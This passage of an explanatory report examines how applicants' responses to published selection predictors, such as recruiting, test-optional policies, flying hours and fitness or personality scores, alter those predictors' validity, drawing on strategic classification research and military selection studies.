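Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 percent of water polo players who volunteer unprompted pass, compared with 20 percent of other candidates, so players are twice as likely to pass. The Navy then recruits an equal number of additional players, and 25 percent of them pass. The pass rate for all players falls to 32.5 percent, making them about 1.6 times as likely to pass as other candidates. With three recruited players for every volunteer, they would be about 1.4 times as likely. This weakening of the link between water polo and passing is concept shift, even though only the mix of people has changed. Nobody has gamed the rule,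 and the original finding was correct about the people it covered.

The recruiters' gain depends on who would otherwise have filled the places. If 100 recruited players replace 100 other candidates, the Navy gets only 5 more graduates, rather than the 20 more predicted from the original ratio. If another 100 players had already volunteered, the number of water polo players among the graduates rises from 40 to 65. An analyst who counted graduates, as in the Arkansas example, would conclude that the pattern had grown stronger, even though the players' advantage had fallen.

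No later check of the Gallup findings seems to be public. A useful check would compare players who volunteered on their own with players recruiters approached because of the study.

### Recruiters' influence and the decision to quit

There is some evidence that people who volunteer because of a recruiter are less likely to last. *A Mixed Methods Study of Ranger Attrition* (Coombs, 2023) surveyed soldiers trying to join the 75th Ranger Regiment, an elite Army unit. The regiment invites about 2,800 candidates a year to a preparation phase. Roughly half go on to the eight-week selection programme, and about half of those leave during it.

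Coombs could match 306 candidates' entry surveys to their results at the end of the preparation phase, by which time 186 had left and 120 had advanced. On a five-point scale, those who left had rated a recruiter's influence on their decision to volunteer at 2.95 on average, compared with 2.47 for those who advanced. Coombs also cites a study of Marine reconnaissance training with a similar result. Recruiters may be persuading the wrong people, or hesitant candidates may need more persuading and would probably have quit anyway. Either explanation would make recruited water polo players less likely to pass than volunteers.

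Those who advanced also scored higher on intrinsic motivation, such as wanting a challenge or wanting to deploy (4.80 against 4.54), and on satisfaction with the Rangers, the work and the people around them (4.23 against 3.84). Interest in pay and promotion made no difference, although Ranger leaders believed that candidates who come for the money are more likely to leave. Of the candidates recruited from within the Army, 57.4 percent advanced, compared with 35.9 percent of everyone else, but recruiting route was not a significant predictor once the model included rank and fitness.

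The most accurate model used fitness, rank, intrinsic motivation, satisfaction and recruiter influence, and classified 74.2 percent of the candidates correctly. Predicting that everyone would leave would have been correct for 60.8 percent of them. (The dissertation mistakenly gives 60.8 percent as the share who passed.) Coombs fitted and tested the model on the same 306 people, so it would probably be less accurate on a new group.

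This model predicts attrition, which combines several reasons for leaving. In a larger set of 412 leavers, 49.8 percent said they had withdrawn voluntarily, 26.9 percent had left for medical reasons, 9.2 percent had failed the psychological screening and 6.0 percent had broken the rules. An injured soldier and one who changed his mind both count as attrition, although they may have little in common.

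Voluntary withdrawal also depends on what happens to people who quit. A soldier who leaves Ranger selection gives up extra pay and much faster promotion, but he keeps his job in the Army. He loses much less than he would if quitting meant leaving the Army.

If the staff change what entrants lose by quitting, the pass rate can change without any change in ability. In the invented course, 100 of the 200 entrants leave, 50 of them by choice. If the staff introduce a bonus for graduates and 20 of those 50 stay as a result, and 12 of the 20 graduate, the course has 112 graduates instead of 100 from the same entrants.

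Deleting everyone who quit from the records would be a mistake, because a model fitted only to those who stayed would leave out much of what goes wrong on a hard course. People often quit when they are doing badly, so choice and ability are hard to separate. Coombs describes research on British infantry recruits whose poor performance and falling confidence reinforced each other until they left.

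Some courses are also meant to encourage people to quit. In *Assessment and Selection for U.S. Air Force Special Warfare*, Krueger, Robson and colleagues (2024) list a realistic preview of the job among the four aims of that force's selection course, and conclude that the course's simulations are effective at encouraging self-selection. A candidate who quits because he discovers there that he doesn't want the job spares himself and the Air Force a longer and more expensive course. If the Air Force could give him the same preview before he applied, he might not apply. Attrition would then fall, but the records would no longer include his result, which would have helped show how people who leave differ from people who stay.

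### Scores that applicants keep to themselves

Under a test-optional policy, university applicants can choose to apply without showing the college their score on an admissions test such as the SAT. Dartmouth College adopted such a policy in 2020 because of the pandemic. According to BestColleges' *Is Test-Optional College Admissions a DEI Policy?*, 46 percent of applicants asked the admissions office not to consider their scores while the policy was in force.

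Many applicants misjudged whether submitting their test scores would help them. In *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) compared two years in which Dartmouth required scores with two in which it didn't. This was possible because colleges can see many of the withheld scores once admissions are over. High-achieving applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds submitted their scores too rarely, and the researchers estimate that submitting raised such an applicant's chance of admission from 2.9 to 10.2 percent.

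Hundreds of these applicants had scores of around 1,400, according to an earlier memo by the researchers, quoted in Barrington Hills Observer's *A top college reinstates the SAT and we commend them* (2024). The applicants thought this was too low, but the admissions office judged scores against an applicant's background and would have taken theirs as evidence that they had done well in difficult circumstances. Candidates in the model of Horowitz and colleagues have a correct figure for people like themselves, whereas these applicants were guessing at the rule, and those with the most to gain from disclosing their scores often guessed wrong.

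Published averages could make such guesses worse. Suppose a college's applicants score 1,300, 1,400, 1,450, 1,500 and 1,550, in equal numbers every year, for an average of 1,440. If next year's applicants see that average and everyone below it withholds their score, the average submitted score rises to 1,500. The year after, applicants with 1,450 also withhold, and the average reaches 1,525. The college appears to attract stronger applicants each year, although the only change is in who submits scores.

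Dartmouth's experience may not apply everywhere. Gigafact (2024) cites research in which test-optional policies increased the diversity of enrolment at 100 private universities. One reason is that a test requirement deters people from applying at all. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, cite an estimate that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college, another five would do so but never take a test. They also report that after the University of California, Berkeley dropped a test requirement for graduate school, total applications rose by 19 percent and applications from under-represented minorities to doctoral programmes rose by 42 percent. (The comparison was with a year partly before the pandemic, so the test may not account for all of the increase.)

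Garg and colleagues (revised 2026) model the trade-off for a college that either requires a test or ignores it. In the model, two groups of students are equally able on average, but grades and recommendation letters tell the college less about the disadvantaged group. A test can reveal strong students in that group whom the college would otherwise miss. If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average ability of the students admitted from both groups, and may increase or reduce diversity. If enough disadvantaged students can't take the test, dropping it increases diversity and can also raise average ability, because students who were shut out can now apply. In simulations based on data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved every measure in some cases and worsened every measure in others.

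Colleges have adopted different policies on admissions tests. The University of California stopped considering SAT scores, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reinstated its testing requirement in 2022. Dartmouth announced in February 2024 that it would also reinstate its requirement, starting with the class of 2029, but KQED's *Dartmouth will again require SAT, ACT scores. Other colleges won't necessarily follow* cautioned against expecting a general return to testing.

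When one college requires a test and its rival doesn't, a stronger student may skip the test while a weaker one takes it. Suppose a student values a place at the preferred college at 10, a place at the test-free rival at 6, and avoiding the test at 1. If the student's grades are too weak for the rival, the test is worth taking for at least a 10 percent chance of getting into the preferred college. A slightly stronger student is certain of a place at the rival and would gain only 4 by moving up, so the test is worth taking only if the chance is at least 25 percent. If their chances are 15 and 20 percent, only the weaker student takes the test. Garg and colleagues show that the preferred college can end up with less able students, on average, than its rival.

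## When does preparing for a selection model make a better trainee?

Applicants who stay in the pool can still raise their scores by preparing. Researchers call preparation gaming if it raises a predictor without raising the chance of success in training, and improvement if it raises both. A course gains from improvement and usually loses from gaming, but a better run time or test score looks the same in the records either way.

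### Books that nobody reads

Much of the early theory treats all preparation as gaming. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils tend to do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents who learned of the rule could cheaply buy many books that nobody reads.

The researchers model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features before Jury applies it, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he changes his features if doing so would turn a rejection into an acceptance and cost less than 2. Otherwise he leaves them alone. Jury tries to classify people correctly according to their original features.

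Jury often does best with a tougher rule. Suppose the invented course wants everyone whose honest written score is above 60, and each extra point from test-taking tricks lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.1. Applicants will then use tricks if they need fewer than 20 extra points to reach the cut score. If the staff publish a cut score of 60, they admit everyone whose honest score is above 40. If they publish 80, they admit exactly the people they wanted, because only applicants with honest scores above 60 will make up the difference.

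This accuracy places a burden on applicants. Somebody with an honest score of 61 has to add 19 points by learning tricks that are no use on the course, and somebody with an honest 75 who refuses to learn them doesn't get in. The tougher cut also depends on everyone facing the same cost per added point. If a rich applicant pays only 0.05 a point, he can get from 41 to 80, and the staff can no longer distinguish him from the person with 61.

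Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of costs. This class includes any case where the cost of a set of features doesn't depend on how the person acquired them, as when 100 books have a fixed price. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using assumed costs for the spammers. It beat a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

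Hardt and colleagues don't think an organisation can keep its rule secret for long, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out the rule from the organisation's decisions.

Their game doesn't account for improvement, since Jury judges everyone on their original features. If parents read the new books to their children, and the children did better at school as a result, Jury would still count admitting the children as a mistake.

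### Making study worthwhile

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) allow for both useful and useless preparation. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, or can cheat on the test or copy the homework from the internet.

Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, while an hour of study adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If the two marks count equally, the student studies, because an hour of study adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3. Study raises the grade most whenever the test carries between one-third and two-thirds of it, as long as each further hour adds the same number of points.

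If each trick added 5 points an hour, no weights would work. The student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a teacher can induce a given kind of effort if, and only if, the student can't replace it with something that takes less time and gives marks at least as good.

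They also prove that if some rule under which higher marks never hurt can induce the effort, a simple weighted sum can too. Organisations that already use weighted sums therefore don't need a more complicated kind of rule. However, the weights that encourage useful preparation needn't be the ones that predict best. A regression on old records might put 80 percent of the weight on the test because past students had no reason to cheat on it. That weight would give next year's students a reason, and they would start cheating.

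The theory assumes that people know the rule and how their efforts affect their marks. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) extends it to people who may misunderstand either, as real applicants often do. For example, an applicant may have heard that a selection board likes flying experience but not know whether the board cares about hours, a licence or the quality of the lessons.

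Repeated tests can also encourage useful effort, even with only one measure. If gaming is easier than improving and a single test decides the outcome, a rational applicant will game it. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, consider a series of tests in which people move up a level when they pass and down when they fail. In their model, applicants keep some of their skill from one test to the next, but have to repeat the effort of gaming each time.

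If people value the next stage at a fraction β of the present one and keep a fraction γ of their skill between stages, the long-run effort per unit of improvement is only (1 − βγ) times the immediate effort. When β and γ are both 0.9, that is 0.19 times, so improvement can sometimes be the better choice even when gaming takes a fifth as much immediate effort.

How people respond then depends largely on where the organisation sets the cut score. In the two-level version, if the cut is very high, everyone either games or gives up. If it is in a middle range, people already close to it improve, those further away game, and those furthest away do nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a series of rising cut scores can make honest effort the best choice at every step. This suggests an advantage to selecting people in several stages, as long as honest work can get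 them from each stage to the next.

### Which way the cause runs

Staff who find a new predictor in old records usually don't know whether raising it would help anyone. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, which are programs that volunteers write in public. Contributing might make people better programmers, or good programmers might just like to contribute, in which case a poor programmer who started contributing wouldn't improve. The company's records could show the same correlation either way.

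Their definition of improvement depends on what happens when people respond to the rule:

improvement = average true outcome after people respond − average true outcome before

The rule encourages improvement if the figure is positive, and gaming otherwise. In the invented course, 300 of the 1,000 applicants were capable of graduating. If applicants prepared for a new rule in ways that made 330 of them capable, the improvement would be 0.03. Because the figure is an average, it could be positive even if some applicants had become worse, for example by injuring themselves in training.

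Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing rules that encourage improvement requires working out cause and effect. A method that always found such a rule, or correctly reported that none existed, could also be used to find the direction of causes. An analyst could give it two related facts, such as contributions and skill, and specify that people can change only their contributions. If the method found a rule that improved skill, contributions must affect skill; if it reported that no such rule existed, the influence must run the other way. By repeating this for each pair of related facts, the analyst could work out the direction of every cause. That can't be done in general from ordinary records, so the method can't work from them alone.

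An experiment can still show which way a cause runs, and staff may already know from experience. But the theorem's proof leaves out hidden common causes, which are a serious worry in selection. Motivation, for example, could lead people both to take flying lessons and to persist on a hard course, even if the lessons taught them nothing useful.

Miller and colleagues show that a predictor can encourage applicants to improve even if it doesn't itself cause success, so an organisation that wants to avoid gaming needn't drop every such predictor. For example, an interview about flying doesn't make anyone a better pilot, but learning to fly may be the easiest way to give good answers. In that case, a rule that uses only the interview still produces better pilots. If memorizing good answers is easier, the same rule leads applicants to game the interview.

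### Advice to rejected applicants

A rejected applicant may ask what to change before applying again. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies whether an organisation's advice on this still works after many people have followed it and the organisation has refitted its model.

In their main example, a software employer's model favours people who have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Earning a degree teaches people something, but GitHub activity is easy to fake because automatic tools can make a contribution every day. If the company advises people to be more active and many of them use such tools, activity stops indicating skill. The refitted model then gives it no weight, and the company turns down the people who took its advice.

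König and colleagues prove that, without hidden common causes, advice can fail in this way only if it involves effects of being qualified, such as GitHub activity. These effects can do harm if the company tells people to change them, as above. They can also do harm if the company uses them to decide whom to advise, because then even good advice can fail.

They show this with an example in which half of all applicants have a degree. The company can't see applicants' independence, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. People with a degree are qualified if their independence is above 0.45, and people without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, while people without one are active if and only if they are qualified. The company accepts anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be qualified, so it accepts all the degree holders, 55 percent of whom are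 qualified, and everyone else who is active. It advises the applicants it rejects to get a degree.

The degree does help, and about 18 percent of those who follow the advice become qualified. But they were less independent to begin with, so as a group they are weaker than the original degree holders. Suppose the company refits its model to 800 records of original applicants and 200 of people who got a degree on its advice. The data now include 600 degree holders, of whom about 256, or only 43 percent, are qualified. The new model therefore rejects every degree holder, including the ones who were always qualified.

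König and colleagues also ran simulations, including one that used college admissions data, with first-year grades as the criterion. After the model was refitted, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80 percent among people advised on the easiest way to satisfy the model, but didn't fall among those advised on the easiest way to become qualified. The researchers deliberately made the effects easier to change than the causes, so 80 percent isn't an estimate for real colleges. They suggest that organisations recommend only changes that will make people better qualified.

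### What preparation does to a correlation

Suppose a written test has a validity coefficient of .40, and next year's applicants prepare for it. How the coefficient changes depends on whose scores rise and whether the higher scores reflect real improvement in what the test measures.

If everyone gains the same number of points and nothing else changes, the coefficient stays at .40, because a correlation depends only on how people compare with each other. But some applicants who would have missed the cut score now reach it. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the cut score is 50, so half the applicants reach it. If everyone gains 10 points, 84 percent reach it, and a person who now scores 55 has the same chance of graduating as one who used to score 45. Raising the cut to 60 would fix this, but an analyst who looked only at the coefficient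 wouldn't know to do it.

Now suppose that some applicants learn tricks and others don't, and that the points they gain vary as much as ability does but have nothing to do with either ability or success. The score is then the sum of two equally variable parts. Its variance doubles, so its standard deviation rises by a factor of √2, while its covariance with success stays the same. The result is

new coefficient = .40/√2 ≈ .28

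If the variance of the gaming were only a quarter of the variance of ability, the coefficient would be .36, and if it were three times as large, the coefficient would be .20.

Gaming probably isn't independent of ability, though. In Hardt and colleagues' game-theoretic model, people who would pass anyway don't game. If weaker applicants game more and the correlation between ability and gaming is −.5, the coefficient falls to .20 instead of .28. If stronger applicants are also better at learning tricks and the correlation is +.5, the coefficient falls only to .35.

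Preparation that builds the skill itself raises the pass rate, but it can move the coefficient in either direction. Take 200 entrants, and suppose that 70 percent of the top half by score graduate and 30 percent of the bottom half do, which again gives a coefficient of .40. Everyone then prepares, without changing halves:

| Who gains more | Top half graduating | Bottom half graduating | Graduates | Validity coefficient |
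|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has prepared | 70% | 30% | 100 | .40 |
| The bottom half | 80% | 60% | 140 | .22 |
| The top half | 90% | 40% | 130 | .52 |

The course does best when its weaker entrants catch up, but that is also when the test looks least predictive. Here the coefficient fell from .40 to .22, while the top half graduated more often than before. Their higher pass rate is evidence against gaming, which an analyst might otherwise infer from the lower coefficient. When people game a test, those with a given high score tend to graduate less often.

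### Counting flying hours

Flying lessons could be gaming, improvement or a mixture, which makes the US Air Force's pilot score a useful test of the theory. When Trent and Aguilar validated the score in 2020, its code for logged hours had ten bands, numbered from 0 to 9. They calculated the predicted chance of completing pilot training for people in each band:

| Logged hours | Code | Predicted chance of success |
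|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1–5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 6–10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 11–20 | 3 | 0.84 |
| 21–40 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 41–60 | 5 | 0.91 |
| 61–80 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 81–100 | 7 | 0.91 |
| 101–200 | 8 | 0.92 |
| 201 or more | 9 | 0.97 |

The code alone had a validity coefficient of .23 for completing primary training. The full score had a coefficient of .39, or .37 without the code. This small difference may understate the importance of flying, because the score without the code still reflects some of what people learn in the air. Its written test covers aviation knowledge and instrument reading, and applicants with more flying hours tended to do better on it (the correlation was .40).

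Applicants could easily find out how the rule worked from official guidance. For example, *Flying Hours*, a page by the 187th Fighter Wing, an Air National Guard unit, called it "imperative" to keep flight time updated to stay competitive. It said that the last update was due 90 days before the selection board, and that applicants would reach the highest code at 201 hours, after which further updates wouldn't change their scores. The page advised applicants to record their hours, not to buy more, but a reader with 190 hours would have known that another 11 would earn the highest code.

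Four of the nine steps in the code came from hours beyond the first 60. At an invented price of $200 an hour, an applicant who went from 60 hours to 200 would have spent $28,000. The extra hours would have raised the code from 5 to 8 and the predicted chance of success from 91 to 92 percent. If the curve shows how much those hours help people, nearly all of that money went on gaming, even if the applicant wanted to be a better pilot.

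The top band is an exception. People with more than 200 hours had a 3 percent predicted chance of failing, compared with 9 percent for people with 41 to 60 hours. Trent and Aguilar describe the curve after 60 hours as "a relative plateau" and give no margins of error for the bands. The lower figure for the top band could be due to chance, or its members could be a different kind of applicant, such as working pilots.

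### Skill, money or motivation?

The curve compares different people, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same person flew more. Somebody with 50 hours of flying may have learned to fly, may come from a rich family, or may want to be a pilot more than somebody with none does.

There is some evidence for skill in the grades that Trent and Aguilar report. In primary training, the flying-hours code correlated .20 with trainees' daily flying grades, but only .09 with their grades in classroom subjects such as weather and navigation. Among trainees who went on to learn to fly transport and tanker aircraft, the figures were .23 and .09. The written test, by contrast, correlated .31 with both kinds of grade in primary training. If hours were mainly a sign of ambition or hard work, they ought to have predicted the classroom grades better than they did. (Natural talent would also fit these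 figures, since people who find flying easy may take more lessons.)

The advantage may sometimes be temporary. Among trainees for remotely piloted aircraft, the code correlated .18 with flying grades in the first phase of training and .04 in the next, perhaps because those with earlier lessons started ahead and the others soon caught up. The correlation did not decline this way among transport and tanker trainees.

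Motivation seems to explain more of the rise at the beginning of the curve. The predicted chance of success rises by eight percentage points between people with no hours and people with one to five, the largest step between any two bands. A few lessons might teach a beginner a surprising amount, but they also show that a person cares enough to book them, and people who got airsick or bored may have given up on becoming pilots before the Air Force ever saw them. The band from 41 to 60 hours is similarly ambiguous, because people typically earn a private licence in that range. Its members have had more practice, and many have also shown that they can finish a flying course.

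Money affects who flies. Trent and Aguilar compared 1,741 applicants who said their family income had been below average with 7,641 who said it had been average or higher. The average code for flying hours was 1.70 in the first group and 2.31 in the second. That difference is small relative to the spread within each group, and the correlation between income group and flying hours is only about .08. Even if income group completely determined who passed, it could account for only about a third of the .23 correlation between hours and success. But income group is a crude measure, because two families with average incomes may differ in whether they can pay for flying lessons or live near an airfield.

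Selection may also have distorted the curve. Applicants with no hours needed better test results to reach the same overall score, so those who got into training may have been unusually able in other ways. If so, hours make more difference among ordinary applicants than the curve suggests.

Hours up to about 60 most likely reflect some real skill and a good deal of motivation, with family money playing a smaller part. The Air Force needs to know how much of the 21-point gap between no hours and 41 to 60 hours comes from skill, and none of these correlations can measure that.

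### The 60-hour cap

Air Force officials worried about the rule mainly because flying is expensive. In 2019 the University of Texas at San Antonio studied about 10,000 sets of records for the service and found that earlier flying was still associated with success in training. *Air Force confirms effectiveness of a pilot selection tool* (Air Force Times, 2020) reports that the officer in charge of the project had wanted to be sure the Air Force wasn't rejecting people over something inconsequential. In March 2021 the general in command of pilot training said the score put people who couldn't afford a private licence at a disadvantage (Host, 2021, *US Air Force considering changing the Pilot Candidate Selection Method formula*).

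Trent and Aguilar had already tested a remedy, which was to merge the highest bands, leaving six instead of ten. This did not weaken the prediction. The validity coefficient was .40 with six bands and .39 with ten, and the correlation with flying grades was .34 in both cases. They wrote that the change would discourage applicants from paying for extra hours to improve their scores when there was little evidence that the Air Force benefited.

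The Air Force adopted the idea in 2021. That September, the Air Force Personnel Center announced that only an applicant's first 60 flying hours would count toward the score. If the lower bands stayed the same, an applicant reaches the top band at 41 hours, and flying more after that does not raise the score.

The change affects few people directly. Trent and Aguilar estimated that if the Air Force had used six bands in the 12 years before the change, 69 more Hispanic applicants, 47 more women and 26 more Black applicants would have qualified. They warned that a larger share of these people might have failed, because they would have been at the low end of measured ability. Flying hours were a smaller barrier than many people assumed. White and Black applicants differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation on the flying-hours code, but by a full standard deviation on the written test. If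 the Air Force had dropped the code completely, 29 fewer women would have qualified.

Two other changes came at about the same time. Applicants can now retake the written test after 90 days instead of 150, and the computer tests after 90 days instead of 180. They may take the computer tests up to three times, though the third attempt requires a waiver. The Air Force also now accepts their highest composite scores from any attempt at the written test, instead of only the most recent. Air Force Times reported in 2021 that this lets a cadet whose first language is Spanish pass the mathematical part first and then concentrate on the verbal part.

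Cadets at the Air Force Academy and in university officer training corps can also get free ground and flight training. The general who led the review of pilot selection said this would teach them critical skills and make them more competitive before selection boards. The second benefit doesn't depend on the first. If a cadet with no hours gets 50 free ones, the code rises from 0 to 5 whether or not the lessons taught anything that matters in training.

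The free flying could settle much of the argument about what the curve means. Suppose 1,000 cadets who would otherwise have no flying hours each get 50. If the curve reflects skill alone, about 910 of them will complete training instead of 700. If it reflects only money and motivation, the number will stay at 700 and the score will overestimate the chances of all 1,000. The code would then become a worse predictor, because the band from 41 to 60 hours would mix people who paid for their lessons with people who got them free.

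An experiment could measure this fairly cheaply. The Air Force could take 200 people it had already selected, give half of them free lessons by lottery before training started, and compare how many in each half finished. With 100 people in each group, a difference between 91 and 70 percent would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but a difference of five points would not. Without a lottery, the Air Force could still compare cadets who had free hours with people who paid for the same number of hours. But cadets who sign up for free lessons are probably more motivated than those who don't, so motivation could still explain a difference.

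The evidence for the cap comes from people who applied before it, when they still had good reason to fly more than 60 hours. Trent and Aguilar later sorted these applicants' records into six bands. Their comparison shows that the Air Force lost nothing by ignoring those applicants' hours above 60. It can't show how well the score predicts now that applicants can stop earlier, cadets can fly for free, and everyone can retake the tests sooner.

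The course has changed too. *Air Force on track to graduate 1,500 new pilots this fiscal year* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the service has started a new training model, which it hopes will help fill a shortage of 2,407 pilots. A validation that compared recent trainees with those from 2007 to 2018 would therefore have to separate the effects of the new score from the effects of the new course.

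## What happens when special operations candidates learn which measures predict success?

A special operations candidate who wants to do 20 more push-ups has to train hard for months, but he can raise his score on a questionnaire in seconds by claiming to be well organised. A model of who completes the US Army's Ranger course uses both kinds of measure, and a commercial coach has since shared its results with candidates.

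### The Ranger model

In *Modeling Attrition in a Military Selection Context*, Coombs (2020) used the records of 748 soldiers who started the eight-week course in 2019. Before the course, each soldier did push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run, each scored out of 100. They also took an IQ test and a questionnaire covering 15 personality traits. After Coombs removed two faulty records, the data covered 338 graduates and 408 soldiers who left the course.

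Coombs's final model had an area under the curve of .784, which means that it would give a randomly chosen graduate a higher score than a randomly chosen leaver about 78 percent of the time. Random guessing would score .5 and a perfect model would score 1. With a cut-off that balanced the two kinds of error, the model classified about 72 percent of the soldiers correctly, compared with 55 percent for a rule that predicts everyone will leave.

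These figures probably overstate how well the model predicts success, because Coombs tested the predictors on the same soldiers used to choose them. One predictor was the pass rate of the soldier's own class, which nobody knows until the class has finished. It helps rank soldiers from different classes, but it can't help staff choose between candidates waiting to start in the same class.

The table shows the strength of each predictor over the whole course, in week one, and in weeks two to eight. Each figure is the odds of success at the best recorded score divided by the odds at the worst, with everything else equal. A dash means Coombs left the predictor out of that model.

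| Predictor | Whole course | Week one | Weeks two to eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-ups | 8.60 | 3.51 | 7.54 |
| Conscientiousness | 8.33 | – | 7.01 |
| Class pass rate | 7.59 | 2.85 | 8.27 |
| Two-mile run | 7.15 | 6.43 | 5.20 |
| Non-verbal IQ | 4.51 | – | 2.83 |
| Sit-ups | 3.46 | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Low openness | 3.22 | 4.15 | – |
| Sociability | 2.34 | – | – |
| Responsibility | – | 5.51 | – |
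| Cooperativeness | – | 3.61 | 3.37 |
| Social confidence | – | 3.05 | – |
| Low anxiety | – | – | 3.19 |

As with the chess players' tripled odds, these odds ratios are larger than the corresponding ratios of the chances of passing. If the slowest runner has a 20 percent chance of passing, the fastest has a 64 percent chance, which is about three times as high, not seven.

In week one, 145 soldiers left. The course has no pass-fail test that week, so most of them must have quit or got hurt. Run scores were still the strongest predictor, followed by responsibility and low openness. Openness here combines complexity of thought, breadth of interest and tolerance. After week one, openness was no longer a predictor, but conscientiousness and low anxiety became predictors.

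Coombs suggests that soldiers who did badly on the early fitness tests lose confidence and quit before they can fail. If so, publishing the predictors could lead people to quit, because a slow runner who reads that slow runners rarely finish has one more reason to give up in week one. Run times would then predict attrition better than before, even though nobody's fitness had changed.

Coombs thinks very open soldiers may leave because the early routine bores them, and that some might have done well at higher levels of the organisation. A regiment that screened such people out, or put them off applying, would not find out how well they could have done there.

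### From a thesis to a coach's website

The thesis didn't name the course, but Coombs and Hauenstein named it when they published the work in *Military Psychology* as *Predicting ranger attrition* (2024). They cross-validated these models by testing them on records not used to fit them. Fitness was again the strongest predictor, even though the regiment had already used it to decide who could start, and personality again predicted success better than cognitive ability did. They also discussed admitting people based on a single probability score. As of 2023, according to Coombs, the regiment's staff still weighed the test results by subjective judgement.

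Candidates can now read a summary of the findings by Stew Smith, a former Navy SEAL who sells training programmes. Stew Smith Fitness' *Who Will Make It THROUGH Selection?* says that push-ups and the two-mile run best predict who graduates, and that people with high conscientiousness and low openness tend to persevere. It also recommends pull-ups, on which the thesis had no data. Smith advises candidates to build fitness and mental toughness, not to fake anything, but a reader who wanted to fake the questionnaire would know to appear more conscientious and less open.

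The thesis is more useful to such a reader because it prints the whole formula, which gives push-ups and conscientiousness the same weight. A soldier with a 45 percent chance of graduating could move up to 59 percent by gaining 10 points on either push-ups or the conscientiousness scales, which cover energy, organisation and traditional values. If the regiment admitted people by this formula, candidates would find it far easier to raise their conscientiousness scores than their push-up scores.

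### Telling candidates to run

The Navy deliberately publishes the measures that predict success. As director of fitness at the Naval Special Warfare Center, Caviston (2020) wrote a guide for people who hope to become SEALs or join the crews of special operations boats. He reports that run times have consistently correlated most strongly with success, that swim times also predict it well, and that both matter more than strength. He advises candidates to train hard and prioritize running.

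To support this, he gives the fastest and slowest three-mile run times for each group. Times ranged from 15:33 to 22:37 among SEAL candidates who completed training, and from 17:18 to 25:07 among those who failed. These extremes mostly show how much the two groups overlap.

Caviston adds that the benefit seems to level off for SEAL candidates who are faster than 19 minutes, and perhaps at 20 minutes for boat crews. The Air Force's flying-hours curve has a similar plateau. A candidate who has reached 19 minutes might do better to work on something else, but Caviston also tells readers that faster is always better, which makes the advice less clear.

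Caviston treats a fast run as a sign of general endurance, not as valuable in itself. Before Hell Week, the hardest part of SEAL training, candidates must run four miles in 32 minutes, and finishing in 25 earns no extra credit. But general endurance helps people get through one exhausting exercise after another and keep good technique when they are tired.

Publishing the run as a predictor is therefore a good idea only if candidates prepare for it in the right way. A candidate who builds endurance gradually will probably improve both his time and his chances of success, but one who only runs may neglect carrying heavy loads or working in cold water, and may injure himself by increasing his mileage too fast. Caviston does warn about these injuries, and recommends mixing long, slow runs with short, fast ones.

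The best exercise to practise seems to differ between forces. *The Predictive Validity of the Initial Fitness Test for Attrition* (Cote, Stapholz and colleagues, 2026) covers 262 candidates on the two most recent Air Force Special Warfare selection courses, of whom 151 passed. Each extra pull-up went with 12.4 percent lower odds of leaving, compared with 1.6 percent for each extra push-up or sit-up. Each extra second went with 0.5 percent higher odds of leaving on the 1.5-mile run and 0.7 percent higher odds on the swim.

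Cote and colleagues conclude that pull-ups have the strongest effect, but this depends on the units. One pull-up is a bigger achievement than one push-up, and a second is a tiny part of a run. By their figures, one more pull-up is worth about the same as 8 push-ups, 27 seconds off the run or 19 seconds off the swim. A candidate who could take a minute off his run more easily than he could add three pull-ups gets less benefit per pull-up than the headline suggests, though three pull-ups would still be worth more than the minute. (The results also come without margins of error, and with 262 people those could be wide.)

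Candidates must pass the fitness test to continue the course, and their results are also used to predict who will finish. If the 111 people who left include some who failed the test, part of the correlation exists simply because failing it ended their course. Cote and colleagues nevertheless recommend using the results to set recruiting standards and to design training for people who haven't yet joined. If the Air Force does this, its next candidates will have practised the same exercises before they arrive.

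### Does more fitness mean more graduates?

Like the flying-hours curve, these findings compare different people, and those who arrive in excellent shape may also be more committed. Coombs predicts that attrition would fall if the Rangers delayed weaker candidates until they met a higher standard. That prediction assumes that the extra fitness itself would help them pass. If a high push-up score mainly reflects months of self-discipline, a soldier who gets the same score because an instructor made him train might benefit less.

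Most of this preparation probably still improves candidates' ability rather than just their scores, because the courses are so physical. The Ranger course includes a multi-day field exercise, land navigation and combat fitness tests. But there is little direct evidence. Ranger candidates train while they wait between one week and four months for a place, yet Coombs didn't find that the length of the wait consistently predicted success. This is only weak evidence against training, since staff also keep people waiting because they are injured or not ready.

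### When personality answers start to count

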